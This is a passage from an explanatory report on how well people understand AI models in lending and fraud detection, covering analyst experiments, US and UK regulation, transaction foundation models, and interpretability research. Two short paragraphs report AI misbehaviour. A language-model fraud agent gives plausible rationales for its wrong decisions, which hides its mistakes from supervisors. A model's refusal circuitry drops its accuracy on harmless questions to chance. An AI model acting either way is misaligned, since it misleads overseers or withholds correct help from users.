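People had already decided what a credit file should record and how to summarize it, but the result wasn't always readable. For example, the external risk estimate in the FICO data is itself a combination of other risk markers. The additive model shows exactly how many risk points an applicant gets for a low estimate, but to find out why the estimate was low, the applicant would have to ask whoever calculated it.

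## Fraud models and the analysts who use them

Fraud models use many of the same methods as credit models, but the explanations for their scores go mostly to the analysts who review suspicious payments and seldom to customers. Researchers can therefore test explanations on the professionals who would use them and check the analysts' decisions against which payments turned out to be fraudulent.

### How a payment fraud model works

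A fraud model has to score a payment while the customer waits, usually within milliseconds. Many of its features compare the payment with recent activity, such as the time since the card's last transaction or the number of purchases in the past hour. These features change with every payment, whereas a credit bureau file changes slowly.

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes how a large online retailer screened payments for fraud in 2019. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, gave each payment a score from 0 to 1,000. The retailer automatically approved payments that scored below 500, about 82% of the total, and rejected those above 617, about 3%. Analysts reviewed the ones in between, along with some that the retailer's own rules had picked out. They could see the addresses, the items, the customer's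 device and location, and the history of the card or account.

Fraud is rare, so even a good model raises many false alarms. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and a model catches 90% of the fraud but also flags 1% of honest payments. Out of 100,000 payments, it would flag 90 fraudulent ones and 999 honest ones, so about eleven out of twelve flagged payments would be honest.

A retailer learns about a fraud it missed when the cardholder disputes the charge, which can take weeks. If the retailer rejects a payment, it may never learn whether the payment was fraudulent, just as a lender seldom learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. By the time the evidence arrives, fraudsters may have changed their tactics. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (2026), which describes a card-payment risk model from the payments company Ant International, notes that they do so continually.

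Publishing a fraud model's full list of reasons could make it less accurate, because fraudsters can use the list to avoid detection. For example, a fraudster who learns that new accounts look suspicious can open accounts months in advance. Borrowers also adapt to scores, but someone who pays down a credit card usually does become a safer borrower. Secrecy is therefore much easier to justify for fraud models than for most companies' credit scores.

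Card issuers began using neural networks against fraud in the early 1990s, decades before most lenders considered them for credit decisions. This was probably easier because issuers didn't have to write to a customer every time they declined a payment.

### When a fraud refusal still requires a notice

Regulation B generally doesn't count a declined card payment as an adverse action, so a bank that blocks a purchase because it looks fraudulent usually doesn't have to give reasons under ECOA. The bank does have to give reasons if the refusal amounts to closing the customer's account or worsening its terms, or if the bank turns down a request for a higher credit limit.

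Refusing an application for credit is an adverse action even if the lender suspects fraud. The applicant is entitled to the specific reasons for the refusal, whether it came from the credit model or the fraud model. If the suspicion arose from a credit bureau's report, for example because the addresses didn't match, the lender must also make the FCRA disclosures.

The lender can limit what it reveals, because it doesn't have to explain how a factor counted. "Unable to verify residence", one of the reasons on the regulation's sample form, doesn't reveal how the lender checks addresses. But the lender can give that reason only if it is the true one. Suppose the lender refused an application because 40 others had come from the same phone. Citing residence would be inaccurate, and citing the phone would show a fraud ring what to change. The notice rules make no general exception for such cases,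 and an honest applicant who had bought the phone secondhand would need the accurate reason to clear up the mistake.

### Three analysts and 1,300 payments

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations at the same online retailer. Most of the research team worked for Feedzai, which sells fraud detection software. Three professional analysts approved or declined past payments with scores in the model's uncertain range. The team sampled the payments so that about half were fraudulent.

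The analysts first worked with only the data about each payment, then with the data and the model's score, and finally with an explanation as well. Each explanation listed the six features, out of 111, that contributed most to the score, with those that raised it in red and those that lowered it in green. The explanations came from LIME, SHAP's method for trees, or TreeInterpreter, which follows a payment through each tree and records how the prediction changes at each split.

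| Information shown | Payments | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Honest payments declined | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62% | 36% | 16% | 60 |
| Data and score | 200 | 51% | 25% | 20% | 45 |
| Data, score and LIME | 300 | 59% | 27% | 10% | 50 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 57% | 26% | 13% | 43 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 300 | 60% | 31% | 12% | 46 |

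The score made the analysts about 25% faster but less accurate. The explanations seemed to restore much of the lost accuracy, but none of the improvements was statistically significant. Jesus and colleagues concluded that analysts trade accuracy for speed when they get more information from the model.

The fall in accuracy was probably smaller than it looks. The published rates imply that about 46% of the payments in the data-only stage were fraudulent, compared with 53% in the score stage. Because the analysts approved most payments, a sample with more fraud lowered their accuracy. If half the payments in each stage had been fraudulent, the same rates would give accuracies of about 60% and 53%. Approving every payment would have given 50%, so the analysts found the task very hard in both stages.

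The three methods also explained the same scores differently. SHAP and TreeInterpreter had 53% of their six features in common on average, while LIME and TreeInterpreter had 24%. LIME used 34 of the model's features across all its explanations, and one feature appeared in 90% of those explanations. The analysts were less likely to say that LIME helped them decide faster, but their accuracy didn't differ significantly between the three methods.

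### The same analysts under more realistic conditions

Amarasinghe and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Feedzai thought the 2021 experiment differed too much from the analysts' real work. Only about 15% of the payments that analysts review at this retailer are fraudulent. Analysts can also escalate a payment to a senior colleague, which the experiment hadn't allowed. And accuracy counts all mistakes equally, whether the analyst misses a fraud or declines an honest purchase, and whether the payment is $10 or $1,000.

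The team recruited the same three analysts, the only ones available for this work, and gave them payments they hadn't seen before. Each of the seven conditions had 500 payments, with fraud at its actual rate, and the analysts could escalate them. Two conditions were placebos, whose explanations listed randomly chosen features in one and irrelevant details in the other, such as the seconds in the payment time or the last two digits of the internet address.

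To measure success, the team estimated the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions lost. It assumed that approving an honest purchase brings in its value now and three times that value in future business. Declining one loses half the sale on average, because some customers pay another way, and a tenth of the future business, for a total of 0.8 times the purchase's value. Approving a fraud costs three times its value. So

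$$\text{revenue lost} = \frac{0.8 \times \text{value of honest payments declined} + 3 \times \text{value of frauds approved}}{4 \times \text{value of all honest payments}}$$

The team based these numbers on the retailer's data and the analysts' advice. It also assumed that senior analysts always decide correctly but take ten minutes, and the times below include those ten minutes. The last column is the share of decisions for which the analysts gave their confidence the top rating.

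| Information shown | Revenue lost | Seconds per decision | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Escalated | Sure of decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 79 | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% | 12% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51 | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% | 24% |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 67 | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% | 27% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% | 33% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 58 | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% | 36% |
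| With random features | 9.0% | 56 | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% | – |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% | – |

This time the score helped the analysts, who decided about 28 seconds faster on average. Roughly 22 of those seconds came from escalating fewer payments. Their accuracy rose significantly because they declined fewer honest purchases, but they didn't catch more fraud. Lost revenue barely changed, since declining an honest purchase costs less than approving a fraudulent one.

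Adding explanations to the score didn't significantly improve any measure of the analysts' decisions. With SHAP and TreeInterpreter, they took significantly longer, by about 15 seconds per payment. But they felt better about their decisions, and were most confident with LIME, which also had the highest accuracy and the largest loss of revenue. The difference in revenue could be due to chance, but the analysts' confidence wasn't a sign that the explanations were helping.

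Accuracy was also a poor measure of the analysts' value in this experiment. With 15% fraud, someone who approved every payment would have been right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts in any condition. But if fraudulent and honest payments had the same average value, approving everything would have lost about 13% of the revenue, so the analysts were still useful.

The placebos make it harder to blame the quality of the explanations. The analysts noticed that the random and irrelevant placebos were poor. They rated the available information much lower than when they had no explanation, and they were less confident than with the real explanations, but their decisions were about as good. The order of the conditions may have contributed to this. SHAP came first among the explanations and the placebos came last, by which time the analysts may have learned to ignore explanations.

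### Why the two experiments disagree

The 2021 results suggested that scores make analysts less accurate and that explanations partly offset this, while the 2022 results suggested that scores help and explanations add no further benefit. Amarasinghe and colleagues think the earlier sample may have misled the analysts because it contained much more fraud than they were used to seeing.

The published rates imply that analysts with data alone declined 25% of payments in the 2021 experiment, when nearly half were fraudulent, and 22% in 2022, when fraud was only about a third as common. They seem to have brought their usual expectations to both experiments, which would explain why they approved far too many payments in the first.

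The 2022 experiment is better evidence about everyday work, but it can't show that explanations never help. Only three people took part, and each condition contained only about 75 frauds, so the team could have missed a modest improvement. The analysts had little time to get used to each kind of explanation and received no feedback on their mistakes. They also saw only payments the model was unsure about. For those payments, an analyst needs to know whether the score is right, and a list of the factors that raised it doesn't show that.

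In interviews afterward, one analyst described working faster by ignoring explanations that didn't make sense. Another checked each explanation against the data, which may account for some of the extra time. The analysts wanted to know how accurate the explanations had been in the past and whether the reasons matched their team's usual practice. They also suggested putting the important information on one screen. None of these requests requires calculating more precisely what drove the score.

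Research on other tasks suggests when explanations might help. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyzed two experiments in which AI helped people judge texts. Explanations helped people decide whether a text was deceptive, but did little to help them judge whether a text was positive or negative, because those explanations contained little that people couldn't work out for themselves. In *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (2026), analysts looking for crimes that might share an offender often checked the AI's suggestions using their traditional methods.

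Companies could also give the review to a language model, which will always give a reason for its decision. Sharma (2026), in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, tested this on simulated payments by having a language model agent review cases that a boosted-tree classifier was unsure about. On a sample with equal numbers of fraudulent and honest payments, the agent was right 65.0% of the time, compared with 71.7% for a cut-off applied to the classifier's score. When the two disagreed, the agent was usually wrong. It gave a coherent rationale for each error, so a supervisor who read only the rationales would have had trouble finding the mistakes.

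### One model for fraud, credit and marketing

The retailer's model did one job with 111 features. Since 2025, several large payment companies and banks have instead described training a large model on raw transaction records and adapting it to many tasks. They call these foundation models, the term also used for the models behind chatbots.

Stripe, which processes payments for online businesses, trained its new model on tens of billions of transactions. According to its announcement, the model increased the detection rate for card testing attacks on large businesses by 64%. In these attacks, criminals try stolen card numbers to see which still work. Visa's research team complains in *TransactionGPT* (2025) that some other companies disclose only "vague or incomplete information" about such models, and cites Stripe.

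*Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) gives a much fuller description of a model built at the bank Nubank. Nubank turns each transaction into a short series of tokens, the units a language model reads. One token records whether money came in or went out, another records which of 21 ranges the amount falls in, and others give the date and pieces of the text description. A transaction takes about 14 tokens, so the model can read roughly 150 transactions at once. The model first learns to predict the next token in customers' histories. Nubank then combines it with a second network that reads conventional features, such as credit bureau scores, and trains the two together to predict whether a customer will be 65 days late on a payment six months later.

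The combined model was 1.25% better at ranking customers by risk than the boosted trees it replaced, about three times the gain from a typical successful update. Nubank now uses it for credit decisions on more than 100 million people, scoring them all in a daily run that takes about five hours on 60 powerful processors. That would be far too slow for approving payments, but specialized fraud models can be much faster. One version of TransactionGPT takes 0.27 milliseconds to predict the type of business where a customer will next spend money, compared with 84.9 milliseconds for a language model adapted to the same task.

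Nubank has used the same method to build separate models that predict income and spending. Revolut, a financial app company, shares more of the model between tasks. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes Revolut's model of the same name, which learned from 24 billion events in the records of 26 million users. These events include payments, trades, messages from the company and what people tapped on in the app. During training, the software hides parts of a record and the model learns to fill them in. To adapt the model to a task, Revolut trains additional weights equal to 2–4% of its size and leaves the rest almost unchanged.

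PRAGMA's shared network can estimate the risk of default, detect fraud, and predict who will open a marketing message. Its largest version beat Revolut's specialized models on all six main tasks. In fraud detection, it caught 65% more fraud than the specialized model, and the share of its alerts that were correct was 17% higher. But a simple classifier built on its output did 47% worse than the existing system at detecting money laundering. Money laundering often shows up in links between accounts, and PRAGMA reads each customer's history separately. Ant International's model adds those links to customers' histories.

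Broader training can also improve a model's performance on a single task. In *TREASURE*, Yeh, Saini and colleagues (2025) trained a Visa model on six billion transactions to predict many details of each cardholder's next purchase and to flag abnormal behavior. It was about 8% better at flagging abnormal behavior than a version trained only for that. A company that insists on narrow training may therefore catch less fraud.

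Features designed by people can still be useful. In Visa's tests of TransactionGPT on detecting anomalous payments, versions without the handmade features did 87% to 90% worse than the system already in use, while the best version with them did 22.5% better. But Nubank's team could drop 90% of the handmade transaction features that its new credit model had made redundant without losing performance.

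### What is still narrow

PRAGMA's shared network learned to fill in almost any part of a customer's record, so it isn't narrow in the sense of being trained for one kind of prediction. Each adapted version still makes one prediction that the bank can eventually check, such as whether a customer will default. But every task shares most of the model, so retraining that part could change credit scores and fraud alerts at the same time. The adapted versions also lack the short list of named features that made the card model in the first example fairly easy to discuss.

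The models' makers have published little about how to explain individual decisions. Braithwaite and colleagues call the older method of handmade features and boosted trees "relatively interpretable", but give no method for explaining the new model's scores. Ostroukhov and colleagues don't give one for PRAGMA either. Yeh and colleagues' maps of how TREASURE represents businesses place drugstores near grocery stores and US businesses near Canadian ones. This suggests that the model has learned sensible similarities, but an analyst couldn't use the maps to find out why it flagged a particular payment. Visa also keeps the names of the model's inputs secret.

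A lender could still calculate Shapley values for such a model, but it would have to decide which parts of the input to switch. A single token, such as a fragment of a shop's name, would make no sense as a reason in a letter. Switching the whole history at once would give "transaction history" as the reason, which is too vague to help anyone correct an error. The lender would need groups of intermediate size, such as missed bills or cash withdrawals. Finding these in the raw records would mean rebuilding some of the handmade features that the new model was meant to replace.

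With a shared model, it would also be harder to rule out reasons such as salary, which wasn't among the card model's ten features. A model that reads every deposit into an account may well see salary payments. Ostroukhov and colleagues note that regulation limits which features a bank can use for some decisions. To exclude salary from a shared model, the bank would have to find and remove the salary payments from each customer's history.

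## What lenders and supervisors know about the models in use

Most of the evidence so far comes from researchers who tested models and explanation tools. There is much less evidence on whether lenders' staff understand the models they run. Firms have described their own understanding in surveys, and examiners have sometimes checked it. US banks also follow model risk management procedures, which should teach them a good deal about their models even where no law requires them to explain a decision.

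### How banks are supposed to check a model

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on these procedures, usually called SR 11-7 after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted the text in 2017 with technical changes. According to the FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, a bank can lose money because a model is wrong, or because the bank uses a sound model for something it wasn't built for, such as a new kind of loan.

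Developers first document the model's purpose, data, method and limitations. The Federal Reserve's *SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) calls for documentation detailed enough that someone unfamiliar with the model can learn how it operates. For a points scorecard, the table of points provides most of that information. For a boosted-tree model, the documents might describe the training well enough for a reader to rebuild the model, but the reader still wouldn't know why it refused a particular applicant.

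The model is then validated, generally by people who neither built it nor use it. They review the design and the choice of features. They change inputs slightly to see whether the output moves as expected, change several at once to look for interactions, and try extreme values to find where the model becomes unreliable. The regulators wanted validators to have the skill to find faults, no stake in the result, and enough standing in the bank to get them fixed.

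Banks also compare the model with a challenger, an alternative model built to predict the same thing. A large difference between their results calls for investigation, although the challenger may be wrong. The FDIC's text also warns banks not to take too much comfort from a close match. Two credit models trained on the same bureau's records could easily make the same mistake.

Once the model is in use, the bank compares its predictions with what happens. Suppose 10,000 new card customers each have a predicted default probability of 4%. The bank would expect about 400 defaults, and if customers defaulted independently, the number would rarely fall below 360 or rise above 440 by chance. Real numbers vary more than this because a recession hits many customers at once. If 520 defaulted, the bank would need to find out why. Because the full result takes 18 months, the regulators also advised tracking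 early warning signs from soon after launch.

Staff sometimes overrule a model. Under the 2011 guidance, banks were to record the reasons for these overrides and track how the cases turned out. If staff overrule a model often, or consistently get better results when they do, it probably needs revision. In lending, this check works mainly when staff approve someone the model would have refused, since banks seldom learn whether the people they turn down would have repaid.

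These procedures cover the tests of understanding that the notice rules leave out: how a model's output responds to its inputs, how the model behaves overall, and where it is likely to fail. But the guidance was written to protect banks from bad decisions, and it has no procedure for finding the reasons behind a particular refusal, so a bank could follow all of it and still have no reliable way to explain a refusal in its letter to the applicant.

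### The 2026 replacement

On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance with a much shorter text, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the OCC published with Bulletin 2026-13. The new text keeps the main parts of validation, which are a review of the model's design, comparison with outcomes, and continued monitoring. It also keeps the idea that qualified people should be able to challenge a model and get it changed. The table draws on the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* and on a comparison by the law firm Orrick, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

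| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant to | Banks with at least $1 billion in assets | Banks with over $30 billion in assets |
| Review of each model | At least once a year | Depends on the model |
| Validators | Generally independent of developers and users | Rigor matters more than organizational structure |
| Documentation | Enough for an outsider to understand how the model works | "Adequate" |
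| Overrides | Analyze reasons and results | No detailed discussion |
| Checks on computer code | Detailed | No detailed discussion |

The agencies also state that they won't criticize a bank for failing to follow the new guidance, though they can still act against violations of law and unsafe practices. Orrick reports industry complaints that examiners had applied the old guidance more rigidly than intended, especially at small banks. Those complaints may well have been fair, since an annual report on every model can create a lot of paperwork without teaching the bank much. But a bank that stops studying overrides loses one of its few sources of information from its own staff about cases the model gets wrong.

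According to a passage added in the new text, reviewing the theory behind a black-box model may be impractical, and a bank may do better to use interpretability measures or compare the model with others. Because explanation tools varied so much in the tests described earlier, a bank that uses one would need to validate the tool as well as the model.

The definition of a model is also narrower, now covering only "complex" quantitative methods and excluding simple arithmetic and fixed rules that have no statistical theory behind them. A finished scorecard is simple arithmetic, but its points come from a logistic regression, so it probably still counts, though "complex" is open to interpretation. In the bulletin announcing the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring models.

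A footnote excludes generative AI, which produces content such as text, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The agencies excluded both as "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks must work out suitable controls for them under their general risk management, and the agencies plan to ask for comments on how banks use AI. Boosted trees and other conventional machine learning models remain covered. The footnote doesn't define generative AI, and a model like Nubank's is hard to classify because it was trained much like a chatbot's model but predicts missed payments. A US bank with a similar model would have to decide whether the exclusion applies.

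### What firms say they understand

The latest survey by the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published on October 26, suggests that firms know fairly little about the AI they buy. Only 24% of firms reported a deep understanding of their third-party systems, and 81% relied mainly on suppliers' assurances about safety or security. These figures come from *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that summarizes a *Financial Times* report.

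DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that third parties supplied 39% of the AI systems in the survey but 53% of those that firms rated highly material, up from 35% two years earlier. About a third of respondents named limited transparency as an obstacle to using third-party systems.

The previous survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), covered all the AI a firm used, whether built or bought. Of the firms using AI or planning to, 46% reported a "partial understanding" and 34% a "complete understanding". The Bank of England attributes the shortfall largely to third-party models, which firms said they understood less well than their own. That seems plausible, but the report doesn't give separate figures for the two kinds of model, so we can't tell how many firms would claim complete understanding of the models they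 built.

Buying AI from third parties can't easily account for all of the gaps in firms' understanding, since only a third of the uses reported in 2024 came from third parties. Of the firms already using AI, 81% had some method for explaining it, with 64% using Shapley values, so many firms must have had the tools and still not felt able to claim complete understanding.

Neither survey directly tested understanding. Nobody asked staff to predict the scores of ten applications, as FICO's data scientists did with the contest entries in 2018. Firms decided for themselves what "complete" meant, and a firm that builds its own credit model but buys a chatbot might answer "partial" because of the chatbot. The 2024 answers are more relevant to narrow models, because boosted trees were then the most common type, at 32% of uses, and foundation models made up 17%, whereas by 2026 generative AI accounted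 for 56% of the systems reported.

The samples were also small. Responses came from 118 firms in 2024 and 196 in 2026, and 105 of the 2026 respondents completed the full questionnaire. The law firm Burges Salmon (2026) notes that the latest survey was voluntary. The regulators caution against comparing one year directly with another.

### Learning about a model from outside

A lender that buys a model may never see its code, training data or full method. Under the 2011 guidance, banks were expected to get evidence from the vendor about how it had developed and tested the model, what data it had used, and where the model might fail. If the vendor kept the details secret, the bank was expected to rely more on changing the inputs to see how the output changed, and on comparing the model with others. The 2026 guidance is less specific but keeps the principle that a bank is responsible for validating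 the models it buys.

How much the lender can find out about the model depends on the access the vendor gives it. If the lender can submit any record, including invented ones, it can add a credit inquiry to a thousand records and check that the predicted risk never falls. It can also calculate reasons for a refusal with Baseline Shapley, which needs only the model's outputs. The vendor would have to run methods that use the model's internals, such as TreeSHAP and Integrated Gradients.

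If the vendor instead sends only finished scores for real applicants, the lender can no longer find out what a score would have been with one fewer inquiry. It could look for two applicants who differ only in their inquiries, but such pairs are rare. It can still check whether low scorers default more often, so it may know that the score works for its customers but still need the vendor to explain it. The lender is legally responsible for the accuracy of the letter in both cases.

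A lender with unlimited queries can find out how the model scores a recent immigrant with one credit card, but not whether the training data included many such people. The results also apply only to the version tested, so the lender has to start again if the vendor updates the model. If a faulty update goes out to many lenders, they could all make the same mistake at the same time.

### What examiners found

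Examiners can request records and test models, so their findings are better evidence than firms' descriptions of themselves. The most detailed published account is the CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (January 2025), which covers credit card and auto lenders. The CFPB doesn't name the institutions and uses the plural even when a finding concerns only one, so the account doesn't show how common the problems were.

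Some auto lenders used models with more than a thousand input variables. Examiners found that the lenders hadn't validated their processes for choosing the reasons in adverse action notices. The lenders had used these processes on real applicants without good evidence that the reasons were right, though the finding doesn't show that they were wrong. The CFPB told the lenders to test their methods. They updated their procedures and sent in reports on their validation work, and examiners were still reviewing those reports when the CFPB published its account.

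The auto lenders also knew little about why their models contained the variables they did. They kept any input that appeared in their analysis to improve accuracy, without having to establish by how much. Some of these inputs may have helped reveal an applicant's race or another protected characteristic, and the lenders had no adequate process for checking this before using them.

At the credit card lenders, examiners found worse outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants than for white ones, and traced part of the difference to certain scoring models. They used free software to look for alternatives that kept the lender's type of algorithm and credit strategy. For most of the models they reviewed, they found alternatives that appeared to reduce the differences meaningfully while predicting about as well. The lenders hadn't searched adequately for such models. Examiners found the alternatives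 by building and comparing models, which doesn't require explaining how the original works.

The instruction to search for alternatives was based partly on the effects test, which the CFPB has since removed from Regulation B. The notice requirement, which was the basis for the instruction to validate the reasons, is still in force.

### Not knowing the reason and not reporting it

In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a settlement with Earnest, a student loan lender, through an *Assurance of Discontinuance* under the state's Consumer Protection Act. According to the National Law Review, the state alleged, among other things, that Earnest's denial notices failed to give the real reasons for refusals because of limitations in the design of its systems, and that its underwriters could overrule the models without proper controls.

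The allegation about notices concerns a failure to pass on the reasons for a decision, which can happen even when the decision is easy to explain. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office reports that Earnest agreed to stop using a "Knockout Rule" based on immigration status. Such a rule rejects applicants automatically and is about as easy to understand as a decision process can be. If a lender rejects someone under this rule but its letter gives another reason, the lender needs software that puts the true reason in the letter, not a more readable credit model. Similarly, if an underwriter overrules a model without recording why, nobody else may be able to find out the reason, even if it was clear to the underwriter.

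The auto lenders' case is harder to classify. Their tools may have picked the right features without anyone checking, or they may have picked the wrong ones. A lender could find out by having an analyst with full access to the model and the records work out the reasons again for a sample of refusals. If the analyst can establish the reasons and the letters gave different ones, the fault is in the reporting. If careful analysts can't agree on the reasons even after settling on a method and a comparison group, the problem is with the model.

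The Earnest agreement also covers a variable called the "Cohort Default Rate", which measures how often a college's former students default on their loans. According to the National Law Review, its use allegedly led to worse results for some racial groups. Earnest's staff could have explained what the variable was, but they would have had to test it to know how it affected different groups of applicants. The attorney general alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for such risks.

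### Trust based on results

A bank could argue that it doesn't need to understand a model fully as long as the predictions keep coming true. This argument has some force, because a narrow model makes one kind of prediction repeatedly and the bank can count how often it is right. Reading every line of a scorecard may not reveal that borrowers have changed since the developer set the points, but a rising number of defaults will. Regulators accept part of this argument, since they let banks use vendor models whose code the banks can't see, provided the banks monitor the results.

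The argument works best for payment fraud. Fraud teams see huge numbers of payments and usually hear about missed fraud within weeks, so they can replace a failing model quickly. A credit model that starts to go wrong may approve bad loans for a year or more before defaults reveal the problem. A model's performance in good years is also poor evidence of how it will perform in bad ones. The FDIC's text warns that users may think a model is safe merely because its decisions have turned out well, and stresses the need for validation when the economy is healthy and estimates of risk tend to become too optimistic.

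Totals can mislead as well. Suppose the model gives half of the 10,000 card customers a 2% chance of default and the other half 6%. It predicts 100 defaults in the first group and 300 in the second. If both groups default at 4%, there are 400 defaults, as predicted, even though the scores gave the bank no information about who is riskier. The bank would notice if it checked each group separately, so monitoring has to be detailed to be of much use. DIGIT reports that only around half of firms in the 2026 UK survey had ongoing monitoring of their AI systems. Many of those systems are office tools rather than credit models, so lenders may do better, but the figure is low for an argument that depends on monitoring.

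Lenders know least about how their models perform on the applicants they refuse, because those applicants have no repayment record to check. A lender could learn some of this by approving a small random sample of them. If it lent to 1,000 people with a predicted default probability of 30%, it would learn their true default rate to within about three percentage points. It would also expect about 300 of them to default, which would cost it money and damage those borrowers' credit.

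Even that experiment would only show whether the lender is right to consider such applicants risky. In the card example, the bank has to examine the model to find out whether it gave more weight to the short credit history or to the recent inquiries, because no amount of data on other people's repayments would show this.

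## What the evidence implies for general-purpose models

A language model, the kind of general-purpose model behind a chatbot, generates text by calculating a probability for every possible next token, picking one, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Credit models are easier to explain than language models because they have named features and a single output, and lenders can later check their predictions against actual outcomes.

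The age of someone's oldest account means something before any model uses it, but a token such as "bank" means little without the words around it, and the numbers a language model calculates from it have no names. The Wells Fargo team could divide one gap in log-odds among ten features. A language model makes 200 predictions to write a 200-token reply, so someone must first decide whether to explain a word, the whole reply or a general behavior such as refusing certain requests. A bank learns within 18 months whether a new customer defaults, but no later event shows whether a chatbot's summary was fair. People can run the code a language model writes, and computers can check its proofs, but a correct answer doesn't show how the model reached it.

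These advantages provide much of the support for the claim that narrow AI is easier to understand. Even so, lenders face difficulties, and those difficulties might be worse for language models.

### What to put in place of a neuron

Ablation is one of the main methods in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. Researchers replace the activity of one part of a network and see how the output changes. They have to choose a replacement, just as a lender has to choose a reference applicant. The replacement can be zero, the part's average activity over many texts, or its activity on a different text, which they call resampling.

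Suppose a neuron, one unit of the network, has a value of about 5 on English text and 6 on French text, and later layers work properly only when the value is in that range. Setting it to zero (zero ablation) could ruin the output on any text, so the neuron would look essential. On an English text, replacing its value with the one from another English text (resampling) would change almost nothing, so the neuron would look useless. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), which tests small groups of neurons in language models, reports a case in which the two methods "disagree completely about the same neurons".

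A stated comparison is therefore just as necessary for language models. A claim that a neuron matters is incomplete unless researchers state what replaced the neuron's activity. Setting the activity to zero can also give the neuron a value it never takes in practice, much like creating a credit record whose utilization doesn't match its balance and limit.

### Many small causes

Blattner and Spiess's tests on complex models suggested that a short list of reasons can leave out most of what produced a credit score. Language models have far more parts than those models, and many of their connections may serve no purpose.

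In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) at the AI company Anthropic trained a single-layer language model to find out what stops people from reading a network's weights as they would read a computer program. A network represents more concepts than it has room to keep apart, so connections form between unrelated concepts as a side effect. These interference weights either don't matter or make the model slightly worse. Some are large even though the two concepts never occur together in real text, so a list of the largest connections could include several that explain nothing.

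Small effects that nobody can explain also add up. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 tiny networks to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They worked out that each network gives the most weight to the largest number and copies it to the output. They then used this explanation to try to prove how accurate the networks were without checking all 16.8 million possible inputs.

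| Basis of the proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Calculations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Running every possible input | 99.9% | about 140 trillion |
| Using part of the explanation | 95.3% | about 34 million |
| Relying more heavily on the explanation | 70.2% | about 2 million |

The guarantee falls because the explanation leaves out many small effects that look like noise, and a proof must cover the worst way they could combine. If 100 unexplained effects of 0.1 each point in random directions, they typically add up to about 1, but a proof must cover a total of 10. The explanation may therefore be better than the 70% figure indicates, since the first row shows that the networks are almost always right. Nobody could run every possible input through a large language model to check this.

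### Testing explanations by intervention

Lenders can check a stated reason by changing the features behind it and running the model again. Researchers can do the same with a language model's text, and can also change what happens inside the model.

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku on 129 questions with two possible answers each, and it got all of them right. When a statement before each question suggested that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the same as guessing. The team traced the fall to a pattern of internal activity associated with refusal, which reduced the influence of the correct answer on the output. Suppressing that pattern raised accuracy to 93%. These results, published in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, are preliminary.

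This is a more direct test than most of those in credit, because the team changed the suspected cause itself and knew the right answers. But an explanation can pass such a test without being the only correct one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines a network with two hidden layers of three units each, trained to report whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Many different parts of the network could each do the whole task perfectly, and each part fitted several interpretations. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds a similar problem in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, where searches found sets of components that looked different but were interchangeable.

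Interventions can still support a precise claim, such as that some set of ten components is enough to keep performance above a threshold. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) calculates how many experiments are needed to establish such a claim at a chosen error rate. The number grows with the inverse square of the margin, so a set that clears the threshold by two points needs about four times as many experiments as one that clears it by four. In recurrent networks, which process their inputs in sequence, the method wrongly certified a claim in 1.4% of 50,000 especially difficult audits, within the 5% allowed. The credit tests had no comparable guarantee.

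### Networks that do one small sum

If a narrow task were enough to make a neural network understandable, that should be clearest in a tiny network trained to do one kind of arithmetic. Researchers have studied modular addition more closely than almost any other such task. It works like adding hours on a clock, except the clock can have any number of hours. On a 113-hour clock, 55 + 71 is 13, because 126 is 13 more than 113.

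In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the design behind language models, on 30% of the possible sums. It soon got all of those right but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

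The team found that the network places the numbers around several circles. Each circle has a frequency $k$, meaning that adding 1 moves a number $k/113$ of the way around. To add $a$ and $b$, the network combines their positions and gives each possible answer $c$ a score that is approximately

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

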